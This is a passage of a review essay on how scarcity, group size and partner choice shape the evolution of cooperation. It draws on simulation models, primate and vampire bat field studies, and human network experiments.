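Whether hard times favour focusing or diversifying depends on what is in short supply. Takano and Ichinose limited the number of places that helpers could offer. Aubier and Kokko varied how often animals failed to find food, and so did Hartman and colleagues. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, varied the number of food patches that individuals could work on together. They studied how much effort individuals would make for one another, not how they would divide it. The results point in different directions:

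| Model | What is scarce | What evolves | Effect of greater scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takano and Ichinose | Places with helpers | How individuals divide their grooming | More focusing |
| Aubier and Kokko | Food, because searches often fail | Readiness to deal with strangers | More focusing |
| Hartman and colleagues | Food, because adults sometimes fail to feed | How bats divide their grooming | More diversifying |
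| Ecoffet and colleagues | Food patches to exploit together | Effort on a shared patch | Less cooperation |

### When animals fail to find food

When foraging often fails, help becomes scarce as well as food. If each individual fails with probability p, a large group contains (1 − p)/p individuals with food for every hungry one. In Aubier and Kokko's model, this number falls from nine to one as p rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Each successful individual sets aside one unit of food, so the supply per hungry individual also falls from nine units to one.

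But failure also creates opportunities to help. The chance that one member of a pair has food while the other is hungry is 2p(1 − p), which rises from 18 to 50 per cent over the same range. In Leimar and Bshary's simulation, a very small donation reduces the recipient's risk of dying about 80 times as much as it raises the donor's. At the donation size that evolved, giving slightly more still helps the recipient about eight times as much as it harms the donor.

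The two models that vary foraging success also cover different ranges. Even in the harsher of Hartman and colleagues' two conditions, adults fail at foraging on only 7 per cent of nights, whereas 10 per cent of searches fail in Aubier and Kokko's most stable environment.

This could matter because Hartman and colleagues' model limits donations. At a failure rate of 7 per cent, a colony of adults would have about 13 fed bats for every hungry one, more than the eight or so donors that a hungry bat needs to recover completely. If more than one bat in nine failed, there would be too few donors for every hungry bat to recover completely. The stronger competition for donors might favour focusing, but Hartman and colleagues didn't simulate such a harsh environment.

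### A partner and something to do together

Nobody has shown that partner choice encourages cooperation in the collective hunts of chimpanzees or carnivores, although it should do so wherever individuals compete for partners. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that these animals may have too few hunts to choose from. An animal can reject a lazy partner only if it has another hunt to join, with both prey and a willing partner. Without an alternative, it will join anyway, so the others don't need to attract it by working hard or sharing fairly.

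The simulation follows 100 individuals in an environment with a set number of food patches. Each generation lasts 1,000 time steps. At every step, the individuals take turns scoring all the patches and moving to the one with the highest score, without any loss of payoff. They then work on their patch and collect a payoff. Patches last 1,000 steps on average, and a new, empty patch replaces each one that disappears.

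Every individual inherits two small neural networks. One scores a patch using the number of others there, their average effort in the previous step, the effort the individual would make and whether it would have to move. The other sets the individual's effort according to how many others are present. Because this effort can't depend on how hard the others work, individuals can't reciprocate or retaliate, and any extra cooperation has to come from partner choice. Ecoffet and colleagues also shift each individual's effort up or down by a fixed amount of up to 1, so there are always better and worse partners. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their total payoffs, and the simulation runs for 1,500 generations.

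An individual that makes an effort x, among others whose average effort is y, earns

F(n) × (5x + 5y − x²/2).

The first term in the brackets is the benefit of its own work, the second is the benefit it receives from the others, and the third is the cost of its effort. F(n) depends on the number of individuals on the patch, n. In the main runs, two is the best number and F is 1. It falls to 0.61 with three individuals, 0.14 with four and 0.01 with five. Two individuals on a patch therefore face a prisoner's dilemma:

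| | Partner's effort is 5 | Partner's effort is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Player's effort is 5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Player's effort is 10 | 25 | 50 |

A player who raises their effort from 5 to 10 lowers their own payoff by 12.5, whatever their partner does. Without partner choice, effort should therefore settle at 5, even though both players would earn more if they both chose 10.

Effort rose above this level only when there were at least 50 patches, enough for all 100 individuals to work in pairs. With 25 patches, each would hold four individuals on average. A fifth individual would cut the payoff of everyone on the patch by about 92 per cent, so nobody would gain by making their patch more attractive. With 80 patches, at least 30 would be empty if everyone worked in pairs, so an individual with a lazy partner could go elsewhere. Assuming that a lone individual receives nothing from others, the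 partner left behind would earn about 8 at an effort of 5, compared with 37.5 in a pair.

Ecoffet and colleagues then fixed the number of patches and varied the number of individuals. With 20 patches, cooperation evolved only when there were more than two individuals and fewer than about 40. With 40 patches, the upper limit rose to about 80. Adding individuals to a nearly empty environment gives everyone more partners to choose from, but above the limit it only makes the patches more crowded.

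Even when patches were plentiful, cooperation never evolved if the best number of individuals per patch was three or more. A newcomer judges a patch by the average effort there, and one individual has less influence on the average in a larger group. An individual that doubles its effort doubles the average if it is alone, but raises it by only half in a group of two and by a tenth in a group of ten. Cooperation also failed to evolve when crowding did little harm, because individuals then had little reason to attract a partner to an underused patch. A penalty for each move also reduced cooperation, because it discouraged individuals from leaving lazy partners.

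These results show that a shortage of opportunities weakens partner choice, but it may not prevent cooperation altogether. Ecoffet and colleagues deliberately excluded reciprocity, which scarcity might even help by keeping the same partners together.

### When the partner is the opportunity

Some kinds of cooperation require only a partner, such as mating or the removal of a fish's parasites by a cleaner fish, so a shortage of patches doesn't limit partner choice. Ecoffet and colleagues cite evidence that the cleaners' clients tolerate cheating when cleaners are rare and become pickier when there are many.

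Food sharing among vampire bats also seems to fit this description. A hungry bat needs a companion that has fed, but the two don't have to find and exploit a patch together. A shortage of places to feed would still leave more bats hungry and fewer with food to give. Its effect on their relationships would then be closer to that of failed foraging in the other models than to that of the loss of choice in Ecoffet and colleagues' simulation.

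As an example of collective hunting, they cite lionesses, which often hunt in groups larger than is best for each hunter. This fits the prediction that scarce opportunities lead to crowding, though lionesses may stay together for reasons other than hunting.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest why people cooperate so much. Human skills make more of the environment usable, which gives people more joint projects to choose from and more reason to be good partners. The simulation supports the link between opportunities and cooperation, but the researchers set the number of patches, so it doesn't test whether better skills would give people more choice in the long run. Population growth could cancel the gain. If new skills raised the number of usable patches from 40 to 80, and the population then grew from 100 to 200, there would still be 2.5 individuals per patch, too many for cooperation to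 evolve in this model.

### Why a medium number of links can be best

The number of partners an individual has is different from the number of individuals around it. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, kept the population at 100 and varied the average number of links in its network. They placed one cooperator among 99 defectors and measured how often its descendants took over. A mutation with no effect on fitness would take over 1 per cent of the time, so selection favours cooperation if the cooperator's descendants take over more often than that.

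A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b and loses 1 unit of payoff for each. When an individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, as in Allen and colleagues' theorem. This rule favours cooperation more than other rules do. Kun and colleagues ran a million simulations for each setting.

Individuals can also change partners. In the runs that compared different numbers of links, a cooperator reconsidering its neighbours replaced a defector with a probability of 95 per cent and another cooperator with a probability of 5 per cent. It could choose the new partner in one of three ways:

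- It picks someone at random, who drops a random neighbour to make room.
- It picks someone at random, and both drop a defector if they have one.
- It approaches a neighbour of one of its cooperative neighbours, who drops a defector if possible.

Everyone keeps the same number of links, because the two abandoned partners link to each other. A defector that loses one partner therefore gains another immediately, and may be able to exploit it. Cooperators still did better with this kind of choice than in a fixed network. When defectors could also avoid one another, random replacement no longer helped cooperation, but the other two methods still did.

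The cooperator's descendants were most likely to take over when individuals had about 14 to 18 links on average. Kun and colleagues explain this as a balance between two effects. When cooperators have only a few links each, one defector can break up a cluster of them. When they have more, a defector takes away only a small part of each cooperator's support and can soon be replaced. But when everyone has very many links, cooperators have so many defectors as neighbours that they rarely form clusters.

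In fixed networks, having more links makes cooperation harder to sustain. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* reports that cooperation declined in three games as the average number of neighbours rose, because cooperators had a smaller share of their interactions with one another. Extra links can also harm cooperation where networks change. In the model from *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, newborns can inherit their parents' connections, and cooperation lasted only if individuals made relatively few links at random. It also suffered when newborns inherited nearly all their parents' connections, because the network became very dense.

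The figure of 14 to 18 depends partly on how Kun and colleagues set the benefit of helping, b. They made b equal to the average number of links, or to twice that number, so each act of help was worth more in networks with more links. When b equals the number of links, k, a cooperator linked only to other cooperators earns k² − k, which is 12 with four links and 240 with 16. They multiplied payoffs by 0.01 and added them to a baseline fitness of about 1, so fitness rises by 0.12 with four links and by 2.4 with 16. Selection is therefore much stronger in the denser network, and the peak might be somewhere else if the benefit were fixed.

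The model also can't show how many partners an individual should have, because individuals in it can't add or remove links, and having more partners doesn't mean giving less to each. It shows which networks make it easiest for cooperation to spread, which is a property of the whole population.

Kun and colleagues compare their result with animal societies, where the average number of associates in their sample ranges from about two in killer whales to 28 in one study of sticklebacks. Coatis and some guppies are close to the model's peak, but several other species are well below it. Many of these figures are based on which animals spend time together, not which ones help each other, so they are weak evidence for the model.

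### Candidates, rivals and ties

Group size is a poor guide to how many partners an animal has. Kun and colleagues give the example of chimpanzees. Their groups average 55 members, but their patrol parties have only five to seven, so a chimpanzee on patrol has four to six partners at a time.

Group size also combines two numbers with opposite effects, the number of candidates an animal could choose as partners and the number of rivals competing with it for those partners. A new group member may be a candidate, a rival or both. The number of ties the animal keeps is a separate quantity that depends on how much time the animal has and how it divides that time.

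Suppose candidates vary in how much help they give, with any amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A chooser has no rivals, has time for one partner, and can tell which candidate gives the most. The best of n candidates gives 100n/(n + 1) on average. Doubling the candidates from four to eight therefore raises the help the chooser can expect from 80 to about 89, even though it still keeps only one tie.

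Now suppose there are several choosers and each candidate accepts only one. The choosers pick in a fixed order, perhaps because some are more attractive partners than others. Each can expect the following amount of help:

| Choosers | Candidates | First to choose | Last to choose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 8 | 89 | 56 | 72 |
| 8 | 8 | 89 | 11 | 50 |

If only the number of candidates doubles, the help the average chooser receives rises from 50 to 72. If the number of choosers doubles too, the average stays at 50, but the first to choose gets more help than in the smaller group and the last gets less, so a chooser's place in the order matters more.

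Takano and Ichinose's larger groups resemble the second row, but most real groups probably grow more like the third. Adding individuals can also make everyone worse off. In Ecoffet and colleagues' model, doubling the population from 40 to 80 on 20 patches would put four individuals on the average patch instead of two, and each of them would earn about 86 per cent less for the same effort.

Rivals may also respond to competition by offering more help. In *Runaway Competition*, Wild and Cojocaru (2016) corrected and extended a model in which one individual helps all the others, who compete for that help by being helpful themselves. They found that competition does not increase the amount of help indefinitely as the population grows, contrary to an earlier analysis.

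### What holds across the models

Several models suggest that individuals in a very large group should not try to form ties with everyone. Takano and Ichinose's groomers formed ties with only some of the 200 helpers, and Aubier and Kokko's animals became less open to strangers in very large groups. In Leimar and Bshary's simulation, helping nearly disappeared when all 24 members of a group could readily ask one another for help. The result is more convincing because the models reach it for different reasons, including the time needed to meet everyone and the low chance that a particular recipient will return a favour.

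The models of places and patches are also alike in that the number of opportunities matters only relative to the number of individuals who want them. Fifty patches are enough for cooperation among 100 individuals in Ecoffet and colleagues' model, but would not be enough for 200. Likewise, a helper with five places is in much greater demand among 100 groomers than among ten.

There is no such agreement that scarcity favours focusing. Takano and Ichinose's groomers focus because helpers turn away everyone below a cut-off, while Aubier and Kokko's animals focus because the young have to secure donors quickly. Either reason may not apply to a particular species. Ecoffet and colleagues' result doesn't bear on focusing, because their individuals work on one patch at a time and have no long-term ties to divide effort between.

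A drought could cause several of these shortages at once, leaving more animals hungry, fewer with food to spare and fewer places where they can feed together. To find out which model applies, researchers would have to measure each shortage separately, along with how many animals are competing for the same help, rather than rely on records of rainfall or group size.

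## What studies of animals show

Long-term field studies typically record who grooms or sits with whom and how long each animal lives. They rarely measure what the animals lack, so their results are hard to match to a particular model. De Moor and Brent (2025), in *Quality, quantity, and the adaptive function of social relationships*, try to connect field results with models, and argue that the best way to divide social effort depends on what an animal needs from others.

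Some dangers, such as cold weather and predators, threaten every member of a group. Animals can often cope with them by staying close together, which requires only tolerance. A monkey that lets another join its huddle loses little and gets warmer itself. De Moor and Brent call these dangers global pressures and predict that they favour many ties, even weak ones. Other problems, such as fights over food that one animal can defend, arise between particular individuals. Here an animal needs a supporter who will risk injury, and few animals take that risk for an acquaintance. De Moor and Brent call these problems local pressures and predict that they favour a few strong, stable ties. Animals that face both should have many ties but invest much more in some than others.

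This is a version of the argument for a mix of ties rather than the insurance argument, because weak ties would be useful even if close partners never failed.

This account would be weakened if, for example, animals under heavy predation survived better with two close companions than with ten casual ones, or if weak ties did not bring tolerance. But it is easy to fit the account to a result afterwards, because most animals face both kinds of pressure, and De Moor and Brent accept that costs or a lack of partners can stop animals from adopting the best strategy. A fair test requires researchers to classify the pressure before they look at the relationships.

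### Baboons, macaques and giraffes

The best-known evidence for strong ties comes from baboons. Joan Silk and her team followed 44 female chacma baboons in Botswana for six years, according to Calamia's *Female Baboons Find a Secret to Longevity* (2010). Their article, *Strong and Consistent Social Bonds Enhance the Longevity of Female Baboons*, reports that females with strong and consistent bonds lived longer. Longevity matters for fitness because differences in how long females breed account for about half of the variation in their lifetime fitness. Science News' *Strong social bonds help lady baboons live longer* describes a similar result from Kenya, where females with stronger ties to either sex lived longer.

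Results from a third population were more mixed. *The "strength of weak ties" among female baboons* (McFarland, Lusseau and colleagues, 2017) used seven years of data on 21 females at De Hoop in South Africa. The study scored each pair on grooming and time spent close together, and classed a tie as strong if its score was above the group's average. Females with more strong ties were more likely to give birth in a given year, while the infants of females with more weak ties were more likely to survive. The result for survival to 12 months is fragile, because only six of the 47 infants died before that age.

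Relationships among baboons in the same region also changed with the seasons. McFarland and colleagues describe earlier research in which females had constant companions when food was scarce but looser associations when it was plentiful. This fits the models in which scarcity favours focusing. However, females did not necessarily have the same companion from one lean season to the next, so these ties lacked the stability that seemed to matter in Botswana.

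The number of ties mattered more in several other species. In Barbary macaques, the number of a monkey's social bonds predicted whether it would survive a harsh winter, but their strength did not. According to *Temperament Predicts the Quality of Social Interactions in Captive Female Rhesus Macaques*, this is likely because macaques with more grooming partners joined larger huddles, which gave better protection from the cold. Female Masai giraffes in Tanzania survived better if they associated with more females, and male killer whales with more partners survived better when food was scarce. De Moor and Brent suggest that the giraffes and whales learn from others where to find food, but note that nobody has direct evidence of this for the giraffes.

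Food shortages were associated with closer ties in baboons, while having many ties was an advantage in killer whales. De Moor and Brent's account could explain this difference if baboons need allies to defend food and killer whales need information to find it. The difference would be stronger evidence for their account if someone had predicted it.

Close relationships can also be associated with shorter lives. *Stronger social bonds do not always predict greater longevity* reports that strong bonds in female blue monkeys were generally associated with higher survival, but with lower survival when a female's partners changed from year to year. This would make sense if strong ties take a lot of effort to build and that effort is wasted when the partner changes. The findings on yellow-bellied marmots are harder to explain. De Moor and Brent cite evidence that females with more partners are less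 likely to die in summer, when predators cause most deaths, but *Correlated evolution of social organization and lifespan in mammals* cites a study in which more sociable females lived shorter lives. Both could be true if company helps marmots in summer and harms them in another season.

### Comparing types of tie in one population

Ellis, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues, in *Deconstructing sociality* (2019), compared several measures of sociality within one population, which avoids the many differences involved in comparing species. They studied the rhesus macaques of Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico where people feed the monkeys and there are no predators. The study covered 319 adult females between 2010 and 2017, of whom 34 died.

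Females with stronger ties to their top one, two or three partners survived better. Ellis and colleagues report an 11 per cent higher probability of survival for those with the strongest ties to their closest partner. The association disappeared when the measure included four or more partners. Females with many weak ties also survived better, but only when ties counted as weak included more than the weakest fifth of all ties. Position in the wider network and time spent grooming were not clearly linked to survival.

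This looks like support for both strong and weak ties, but the estimates were less distinct than the conclusions. Ellis and colleagues scaled each measure so that the highest value in a group was 10. The table gives the estimated change in the risk of death for each additional point:

| Measure | Change in risk of death (per cent) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Total strength of all ties | −9 | No |
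| Number of ties | −8 | No |
| Number of strong ties, if the top 90 per cent count as strong | −9 | Yes |
| Strength of ties to all stable partners | −10 | Yes |

The four estimates are almost the same, and each has a standard error of seven to nine percentage points. Ellis and colleagues also found that no measure was clearly better than the others at predicting which females would die first. With so few deaths, they could include only one measure in each model, so the study can't show whether weak ties help a female who already has strong ones.

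Females with strong ties to their favourite partners tended to have fewer or weaker connections with the rest of the group. This is some evidence of a trade-off between the quality and quantity of ties in a real population. But at De Hoop, McFarland and colleagues found no relationship between the numbers of strong and weak ties a female had.

### After the hurricane

In September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63 per cent of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago. Temperatures in the open now regularly exceed 40 °C, and shaded areas are about 7 °C cooler. Because researchers had been watching the island's macaques for years, they could compare the same population before and after the storm.

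In *Rhesus macaques build new social connections after a natural disaster*, Testard, Larson and colleagues (2021) studied two groups, with 66 and 93 adults. In the year after the disaster, the odds of finding a monkey grooming doubled in one group and rose by nearly half in the other. The monkeys had more grooming partners, but their relationships were no stronger, and in one group their ties to familiar partners weakened. The monkeys that had been most isolated before the disaster changed the most.

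The details don't support social bet-hedging, the idea that the monkeys added ties because the storm had made their partners less reliable. They don't seem to have been replacing lost friends or preparing to lose more, since only about 2 per cent of the monkeys died immediately after the hurricane and 7 per cent in the next six months, and those that lost close grooming partners did not increase their socialising more than the rest.

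Access to shade is a better explanation. In *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024) extended the research to 790 adults in seven groups. The chance of finding a monkey within two metres of another rose from 18 to 58 per cent in the first year and stayed above its old level for five years. Aggression fell, although rhesus macaques are among the least tolerant primates. The monkeys also sat together more in the cool of the morning, often in the open, so they were not just crowding into the remaining shade.

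Having more neighbours was associated with survival after the storm. Each additional 12.7 neighbours went with a 42 per cent lower risk of death (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 60 per cent), or about 4 per cent per neighbour, in a sample of 431 adults with 155 deaths. Testard and colleagues found no such association before the storm, in a sample of 617 adults with 111 deaths. This result doesn't quite match the earlier finding by Ellis and colleagues that weak ties helped females survive in the years before the hurricane. However, Ellis and colleagues included only females and counted grooming as well as proximity.

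De Moor and Brent cite the hurricane as support for their account, with heat as the global pressure. But one monkey can keep another out of a patch of shade, so competition for shade could equally count as a local pressure. Testard and colleagues had expected scarcity to cause more aggression and less tolerance. The results fit De Moor and Brent's account only if monkeys share shade, and the main evidence that they do is their behaviour after the storm.

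The monkeys' response to the hurricane also provides little evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of time among partners, because a monkey can sit near six companions at once without giving any of them less time. Grooming did not stay consistently higher in the later years, so the lasting change was in tolerance, which takes hardly any time from close relationships.

Other animals have become more sociable after disasters. *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change*, a 2026 review, mentions short-term increases in contact among Atlantic spotted dolphins and among red-backed fairy wrens. The disturbances had driven these animals from their usual areas, so they may have met more often simply because they had moved.

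### Fewer partners with age

Macaques also change their relationships as they get older, becoming more selective. *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques* describes research that followed the same females on Cayo Santiago over time. Comparing young animals with old ones instead might show only that selective females live longer, which is a form of survivorship bias.

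According to a summary in *Social ageing can protect against infectious disease in a group-living primate*, females approached fewer partners as they aged but spent as much time socialising as before. They gave more of that time to relatives and partners with whom they had strong, stable ties. The deaths of partners and avoidance by others did not explain why their circles shrank. In the models' terms, these females moved towards focusing while keeping the same budget. The grooming of older chimpanzees showed that a smaller circle does not always mean a stronger preference for favourites.

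The order seen in macaques is the reverse of the one Aubier and Kokko suggest, but this doesn't refute their suggestion, because the research covers adults rather than animals forming their first ties. An older female may gain less from new partners because she has fewer years left. She may also be more vulnerable to infection, which is a reason to have less contact with others. Both explanations are specific to old age, so they don't show how a young macaque should start forming ties.

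### Why flexible behaviour doesn't test inherited strategies

Most of the models compare inherited strategies, but the macaques changed their behaviour within their own lifetimes. Every monkey could have inherited the same rule, such as "tolerate more neighbours when it is hot", so their behaviour could change completely without any change in their genes.

A standard formula from genetics shows how much slower inherited change usually is. If S is the difference between the average of the parents and the average of their whole generation, and h² is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on, the average changes in one generation by

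R = h²S.

Suppose that monkeys have 10 neighbours on average, that those who survive to breed have 12, and that heritability (h²) is 0.2. The next generation would then average 10.4 neighbours. On Cayo Santiago, proximity more than tripled within a year, which is much too fast for this kind of selection to explain.

Survival data can't separate the two processes either. Among monkeys that had been intolerant before the hurricane, those that became more tolerant lived longer, with a correlation of 0.84 between the size of the change and survival time. Monkeys that were already tolerant didn't need to change. Testard and colleagues conclude that being tolerant after the storm mattered, regardless of how a monkey became tolerant. Selection could therefore have favoured inherited tolerance, the ability to adjust, or both.

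Inheritance may still play a part. *Persistent social isolation reflects identity and social context but not maternal effects*, a study of 429 adults from the same island, cites earlier evidence that some measures of sociality are heritable there. As its title indicates, isolation also persists in some individuals. To test a model such as Hartman and colleagues', researchers would have to find out whether relatives divide their time similarly under the same conditions, and whether individuals that diversify leave more descendants when partners are unreliable. Nobody has done this for the macaques. Testard and colleagues say only that the island's macaques may evolve a more tolerant society if tolerance is heritable and the heat continues.

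### Measuring a strategy

Even without the problem of inheritance, it is hard to tell from a record of relationships how an animal divides its time, because some animals simply socialise more than others. Suppose one monkey spends 60 hours grooming and gives ten to each of six companions, while another spends ten hours and gives eight to one companion and one to each of two others:

| | First monkey | Second monkey |
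|---|---|---|
| Hours spent grooming | 60 | 10 |
| Companions | 6 | 3 |
| Hours for the favourite | 10 | 8 |
| Favourite's share (per cent) | 17 | 80 |

The second monkey is the one that focuses, but the first has the stronger top tie. If sociable monkeys live longer for any reason, strong ties will predict survival in a study that counts hours, even if focusing has no benefit. De Moor and Brent recommend measuring how much stronger an animal's best ties are than its others. The index that Ellis and colleagues used compares each tie with the group average, which corrects for differences between groups but not for differences in how much each female socialises.

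The definition of a strong tie also matters. Several of the baboon studies looked only at each female's top three partners. McFarland and colleagues object that this gives even a loner three "top" partners and leaves no way to find out whether weaker ties matter. Their own method counts every above-average tie as strong, but pairs that never interact pull the average down, so rather casual ties can count as strong. At De Hoop, 383 of the 942 possible pairs had a score of zero. Ellis and colleagues tried nine cut-offs and found that their conclusions depended on which one they used.

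Animals also differ in how many potential partners they have. University of Pennsylvania's *Social Ties Boost Longevity in Female Macaques, Penn-led Study Finds* reports that females with many close female relatives had a higher life expectancy, though the effect faded with age. A macaque doesn't choose how many sisters she has, so having many partners may reflect a large family rather than a strategy of diversifying.

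Births and deaths can shape a network in a similar way. *Animal Social Network Structures Across the Fast‐Slow Continuum* (Walker, White and colleagues, 2026) simulates about 100 animals that repeatedly drop their least preferred contacts and replace them at random. When generations were long, the animals' preferences largely determined the structure of the network. When generations were short, it mattered more whether newborns took over their parents' contacts, because animals died before they had much chance to choose. Two species with identical preferences could therefore have very different networks.

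Finally, health may affect relationships, just as relationships may affect health. A sick monkey may stop grooming and then die, which would make it look as if isolation had killed her. After the hurricane, a weak or low-ranking monkey might have been unable to get into the shade, leaving her with few neighbours and a higher risk of death. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the monkeys also tolerated one another in the morning, away from the shade. But time spent together in the hot afternoon predicted survival better, so access to shade may still explain part of the result.

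### Assigning partners at random

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by assigning partners instead of letting animals choose them. For *Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats*, Razik, Brown and Carter (2022) caught seven female bats at each of three distant sites in Panama and put all 21 in one large cage. After six weeks, they divided the bats at random into groups of three, with one bat from each site, and kept each group in a small cage for a week. They then returned the bats to the large cage and recorded their grooming for another nine weeks.

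The researchers compared the 21 pairs they had forced together with 126 other pairs of bats from different sites. They measured grooming in seconds per hour, then added one and took logarithms so that a few very active pairs would not dominate the result. On this scale, typical grooming nearly doubled in the forced pairs and rose by about a fifth in the others. The difference lasted throughout the nine weeks, so caging bats together for one week changed whom they groomed for at least two months.

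The experiment also found no clear trade-off between quality and quantity, since bats that increased their grooming of new partners did not reduce their grooming of old companions from the same site. If anything, the two tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.25), though with only 21 bats the true relationship could be moderately negative. The bats may have had more time to spare for grooming than the individuals in Hartman and colleagues' simulation, because they didn't have to search for food and had lost most of their partners from the wild.

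In *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats*, Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024) ran two studies to test whether bats recognise a good partner on sight, in which case their first meeting should predict how close they become. In the first study, they scored the first six hours of video after strangers met in small cages. Thirty of 35 pairs sniffed or licked each other, and only three were aggressive. Neither behaviour clearly predicted grooming or food sharing in the 26 pairs that the researchers could follow for the next ten months.

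That sample was small, so for the second study they fitted proximity sensors to 20 of the bats from the forced-proximity experiment when the bats first met. This gave them data on all 190 possible pairs. The time strangers spent in contact during the first 4 to 24 hours did not strongly predict how much they groomed each other over the next four months. Carter and colleagues conclude that later experience outweighs first impressions.

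This result fits poorly with the simplest form of proportional investment. In the earlier example with two helpers, the split after the first ten acts correlates at about 0.92 with the final split, so early chance events largely determine which helper becomes the favourite. Real bats don't seem to commit so quickly. However, sniffing a stranger may not be an investment, and bats may not behave normally just after being caught, moved and fitted with sensors.

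The bats also had some influence over which relationships formed. Razik and colleagues note that proximity alone can't explain why some bats in the same cage form much stronger relationships than others. In an earlier introduction experiment, grooming predicted new food-sharing relationships better while bats were confined together than while they could mix freely. If confinement alone had produced food sharing, the researchers would have expected the reverse. Circumstances seem to determine which bats get to know each other, and the bats then decide which of those relationships to develop. In the wild, a female's choice of roost affects which bats she meets, so her number of partners reflects her movements as well as how she divides her grooming.

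## What experiments and surveys of people show

Experimenters can control how much choice of partner people have, whereas field researchers can only record how much an animal has. Several teams have had people play the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game while controlling how the players find, keep and leave partners. The players earn small sums of money over an hour or two and adjust their behaviour as they learn. These experiments can test the models' assumptions about behaviour, such as whether people avoid defectors. They cannot show which behaviour natural selection would favour, because the money is not fitness and the players do not pass their strategies to offspring.

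### How quickly people can change partners

Faster rewiring helped cooperators in Santos and colleagues' network model. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013), Shirado, Fu and colleagues tested whether the same is true of people. They recruited 1,529 online workers for 90 sessions averaging 17 people each. A cooperator paid 50 units for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 100. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, but they could see what each one had done in the previous round. They played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

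At the start, any two players had a 20 per cent chance of being neighbours. After each round, the software picked a fixed percentage of all pairs and let one randomly chosen member of each pair add or cut the link between them. Shirado and colleagues tried nine of these rewiring rates, from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten sessions at each.

In an experiment by Shirado and colleagues, about 65 per cent of players cooperated at first. Cooperation stayed highest at a rewiring rate of 70 per cent, and declined when ties changed much more slowly or at the maximum rate. The researchers consider the existence of a peak more important than its exact position.

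When ties changed slowly, players had few neighbours and often accepted defectors. Cooperators surrounded by defectors then began to defect too. According to the researchers' fitted curves, if half of a player's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator has a 40 per cent chance of switching to defection, while a defector has a 29 per cent chance of switching to cooperation.

When ties changed very quickly, cooperators couldn't keep defectors away, because players could add a link without the other player's consent. If cooperators always cut their links to defectors and defectors always restore them, a cooperator and a defector are neighbours half the time in the long run, however fast ties change, because each is equally likely to make the next decision. Shirado and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which both players had to agree to a new link. In that experiment, cooperation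 kept rising with the rewiring rate. The decline at high rates may therefore not apply to friendship, which normally requires both people to agree.

Adding a neighbour took nothing away from a player's other ties, so despite the article's title, players didn't have to choose between quality and quantity in the sense used by the models. Players ended up with about ten neighbours each wherever ties could change. "Quality" here means how many of those neighbours cooperate. The experiment tests the effect of rewiring, but not what people do with a fixed social budget.

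The rewiring rates are also hard to translate into real time. *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, by some of the same researchers, cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of close friendships among American adults turn over in four years.

### When some ties are worth more

Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019), in *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites*, let players strengthen their ties. They recruited 384 students in Singapore, who played at least 25 rounds in groups of 12. Both players had to agree to form a tie, but either could end it. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors lost 3 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator lost 5. This is a donation game with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 2, minus 3 points for each player. Because of the deduction,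 even a defector loses points by keeping a tie to another defector, which wasn't true in Shirado and colleagues' game.

In three of the four versions, two players who had been connected for three rounds could agree to multiply the payoffs of their tie. Gallo and colleagues classed players as part of an elite if more than 80 per cent of their ties were stronger than the basic kind:

| Available ties | Average size of elite | Average number of ties within elite |
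|---|---|---|
| Basic only | – | – |
| Basic and double | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Basic and quadruple | 7.9 | 23.4 |
| Basic, double and quadruple | 4.2 | 5.7 |

Players who could go straight from basic to quadruple ties were more selective about which ties they strengthened and quicker to end basic ties with defectors. A large, cooperative elite formed among them. Its members earned 81 per cent of their payoffs from one another, and players outside it earned much less. The players gave up weak ties more readily than strong ones, as Hruschka and Henrich's simulated players did.

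The evidence that this raised cooperation in the whole group is weaker. Cooperation was higher than in the versions with only basic ties or with double ties, but a test across all four versions, each with only eight groups, found no clear difference (p = 0.29). The difference in payoffs was clearer, but this is partly due to the rules, because two cooperators with a quadruple tie each get 12 points instead of 3.

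Gallo and colleagues argue that the intermediate step weakened the elite because it made players less inclined to take an all-or-nothing approach. But the step also raised the minimum number of rounds together that players needed to reach a quadruple tie from three to six. A longer game would show whether the step prevented a large elite or only delayed it.

The experiment supports the assumption, made in several network models, that strong ties between cooperators help them prosper. It doesn't test whether people should focus on a few partners, because a player could strengthen one tie without weakening another. The number of ties was similar in all four versions, and members of the largest elite each had about six ties to other members.

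Melamed and Simpson (2016), in *Strong ties promote the evolution of cooperation in dynamic networks*, measured tie strength by how long a relationship lasted. In both an agent-based model and a laboratory experiment, they found that more valuable ties promoted cooperation by lasting longer. This fits the theory that reciprocity is worthwhile only if partners are likely enough to meet again. However, the effect of duration is hard to isolate because people leave defectors, so cooperation also makes relationships last.

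### Who gets chosen when people are unequal

In McNamara and colleagues' model, more cooperative individuals are better partners, so rejection favours those who make more effort. But people also differ in how much they can give. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, studied what happens when willingness to cooperate is not enough to make some players attractive partners.

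Researchers divided 336 people into groups of eight, who played 24 rounds in pairs. Each player received an endowment of either 75 or 25 units per round and decided how many to put into a joint pot. The software multiplied each player's contribution by 1.7 or 1.3, depending on how productive that player was, and split the pot equally between the two partners. Each group had two players with each of the four combinations of endowment and productivity.

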